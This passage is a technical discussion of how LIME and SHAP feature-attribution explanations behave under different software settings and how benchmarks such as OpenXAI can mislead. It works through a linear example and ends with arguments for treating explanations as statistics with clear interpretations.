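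Programs that build on the original package often change its settings too. KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* turns binning off by default, while Astrapia's *LimeExplainer* leaves it on. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the bandwidth to 25. At that bandwidth, with binning on and ten features, a sample that differs from the instance on every feature keeps 99% of full weight, compared with 41% at LIME's default, so the explanation is barely local.

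Implementations of LIME also differ. The tabular LIME in the explanation library published by the company Euranova draws 500 samples around the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two R packages, iml, which doesn't use bins, and localModel, which creates new bins for each instance.

A benchmark's description of its settings can hide such differences. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal and colleagues state that they use default settings "following the authors' guidelines", but they ran LIME without bins and sampled around the instance. Neither choice is a default of the LIME package.

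### Few samples, few models and averages

LIME's coefficients approach the limit (10, 20) as the number of samples grows. With 5,000 samples, the random error predicted by ordinary regression theory is about 0.4 for the first coefficient and 0.5 for the second, so practically every run ranks x₂ first. With 50 samples, the errors are ten times as large, and about 6% of runs rank x₁ first. Those runs pass the test that compares LIME's ranking with the ranking by the model's coefficients, but the limit fails it. Adding samples would therefore lower LIME's score on this test, even though it makes each explanation a more accurate estimate of the limit.

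The formula for the limit applies to every linear model, but a benchmark tests only the models its designers chose. If the model were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, LIME would return (10, 5) for the original instance, which matches the model's ranking. The rankings would also match for any other positive coefficient of x₂ below 1. A benchmark of such models would show no ranking errors for this instance, and its designers might conclude that the binning is harmless.

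Impossibility theorems concern the worst case, so an explanation method can score well on average on trained models without refuting them.

Averaging over instances can also hide where a method fails. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂, we can calculate how often the three sets of scores agree across the range of the data.

| Comparison | Same ranking | Both signs the same |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's limit and the model's coefficients | 75% | 25% |
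| SHAP values and the model's coefficients | 67% | 25% |
| LIME's limit and SHAP values | 87.5% | 100% |

LIME beats SHAP on ranking if the coefficients are the ground truth, but SHAP is perfect by definition if its own values are. Measured against the coefficients, both methods identify signs no better than random guessing, even though neither contains any random error.

A benchmark would report the 75% as a single score. The formula shows that LIME's ranking always disagrees with the coefficients for the remaining quarter of instances, where x₁ is between −5 and 5 and x₂ is outside that range.

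Agarwal and colleagues partly address this by comparing average scores for different groups, such as men and women. They find gaps for several explanation methods, most notably SHAP and gradient × input on the income data. Group averages can still hide a failure that depends on which bins a person falls in.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
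|---|---|---|
| Convergence theorem | LIME settles on one vector for every model in the class | The vector may not answer the user's question, and the required number of samples may be impractical |
| Formula for the limit | What LIME returns for simple models, and which instances get a zero or an unexpected sign | The software may use other settings, and the real model may not be simple |
| Impossibility theorem | An explanation cannot answer a certain question reliably for every model in the class | The models that cause the failure may be rare in practice |
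| Repeated runs | How much one set-up varies because of sampling | Every run may agree on an unhelpful answer |
| Benchmark with a known answer | How close one version of a method comes to one definition of the answer, on the tested models | The method may calculate a different quantity, and the average may hide failures |
| Benchmark that edits inputs | Whether the model responds to one kind of edit as the explanation implies | Methods that use the same kind of edit have an advantage, and the edited inputs may be unrealistic |

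### Using a theorem to predict a benchmark score

The two kinds of evidence are most useful when an experiment tests a theorem's prediction, as in three of the studies described earlier. Garreau and von Luxburg checked their formula against repeated runs of the actual software. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME agrees with integrated gradients for linear models, then measured how quickly the agreement breaks down in deeper networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks show the failures that their worst-case theorem allows.

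Theory can also predict how default LIME would behave on OpenXAI's logistic regressions. In these models, raising a feature always moves the predicted probability in the same direction, but default LIME gives people at opposite ends of the feature's range coefficients with opposite signs. If the feature is distributed symmetrically, LIME's coefficient should therefore have the opposite sign from the model's for roughly half of the people. In the published results, the unbinned version of LIME almost never got a sign wrong.

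A score near one half would confirm the formula and show that users should not read default LIME's signs as directions of change. A much higher or lower score would be a reason to check for a mistake in the settings, a lopsided distribution or too few samples. Either result would be easier to interpret than a leaderboard position, because the expected score was known beforehand.

For linear models, the multiplier that LIME applies to each coefficient depends only on the training data and the bins, so a developer can calculate it without access to the model. The developer can then look for bins where the multiplier is close to zero, like the income bracket that removed a feature from the explanation in the earlier example. With normally distributed features and four bins, the multiplier is never zero, but it is about four times as large in the outer bins as in the inner ones. A feature can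 therefore rank at the top of LIME's list because the person's value is unusual, even if the model gives other features more weight.

A developer can use such a calculation to choose which instances to test. A benchmark drawn at random from the data may contain few instances where failure is predicted, but one that deliberately includes them can show whether the failure still occurs with a nonlinear model, 5,000 samples and the usual shortlist of ten features.

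### Stating the question first

Predicting the score doesn't settle whether the benchmark is designed to answer the right question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that researchers should settle this first. Von Luxburg also co-wrote the theorems about tabular LIME.

An explanation can be treated as a statistic of a function. An ordinary statistic such as the mean reduces a dataset to a few numbers. LIME and SHAP similarly reduce a complicated model to a short vector, using the model, a distribution of inputs and one instance. To be useful as an explanation, the vector needs an interpretation, which means that it must formalise some intuitive concept and its relationship to that concept must be clear.

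Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a formal definition captures an intuitive concept. One is to show that independently developed definitions of the concept are equivalent, as happened with several definitions of what a computer can calculate. The other is to list properties that any good definition must have and prove that only one definition has them all.

One criticism of feature scores is that they lack a clear interpretation. LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are all meant to identify the important features, but they return different answers, so they cannot all formalise the same concept. By contrast, a counterfactual explanation has a clear interpretation because it describes what would have to change for the prediction to be different.

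On one view, benchmarks cannot supply an interpretation that an explanation method lacks. An analogy is the choice between the mean and the median, which are both useful for describing incomes. People choose between them by knowing what each measures and where it fails, for example that a few very large incomes can pull up the mean. Nobody would choose by running a benchmark on representative distributions.

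The analogy has a limit, because statisticians do compare methods by experiment once they have fixed a target. If the data are symmetric and the aim is to estimate the centre, simulations can show whether the mean or the median has the smaller error. Bordt and colleagues accept that benchmarks can probe the empirical properties of explanations, much as simulation studies do in statistics. They object to benchmarks that try to find the best explanation without first fixing what it should measure.

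Their argument from disagreement also proves less than it might seem to. If several methods return different answers, at most one can capture a given concept of importance, but each may still answer a narrower question perfectly well. The worked example has three such questions:

- How much does the output change when x₁ rises by 1? The answer is 3, the model's coefficient.
- How much does this value of x₁ add compared with the average value? The answer is 7.5, the SHAP value.
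- How much higher is the average output when x₁ is between 0 and 5 than when it is in another bin? The answer is 10, LIME's limit.

The theorem makes the third interpretation possible, because a user needs the formula to know which averages LIME compares. This interpretation is clear, but it may not be useful, since few doctors or loan applicants would think to ask the third question.

The main opposing view that Bordt and colleagues discuss is that algorithmic explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions. On this view, explanations can aim at broad goals such as trust or general understanding, which originally motivated LIME. Bordt and colleagues reply that the resemblance is superficial and that no single statistic is likely to capture something as broad as trust. They expect most explanations to be useful mainly to experts, just as people need training to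 interpret a p-value correctly. Researchers who favour a human-centred approach want explanations designed around the needs of different users, but they also stress identifying the questions people want answered.

In the example, (3, 2) scores better than (10, 20) when tested against the coefficients but worse when tested against SHAP values. Shanklin and colleagues, who regard faithfulness as an incomplete requirement, would expect tests to conflict in this way.

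A metric can be reliable without being suitable for the user's question. A benchmark could give exactly the same score every time and still test a claim that the user never intended to make. For example, a reliable test of average differences between bins would not tell a loan applicant what to change.
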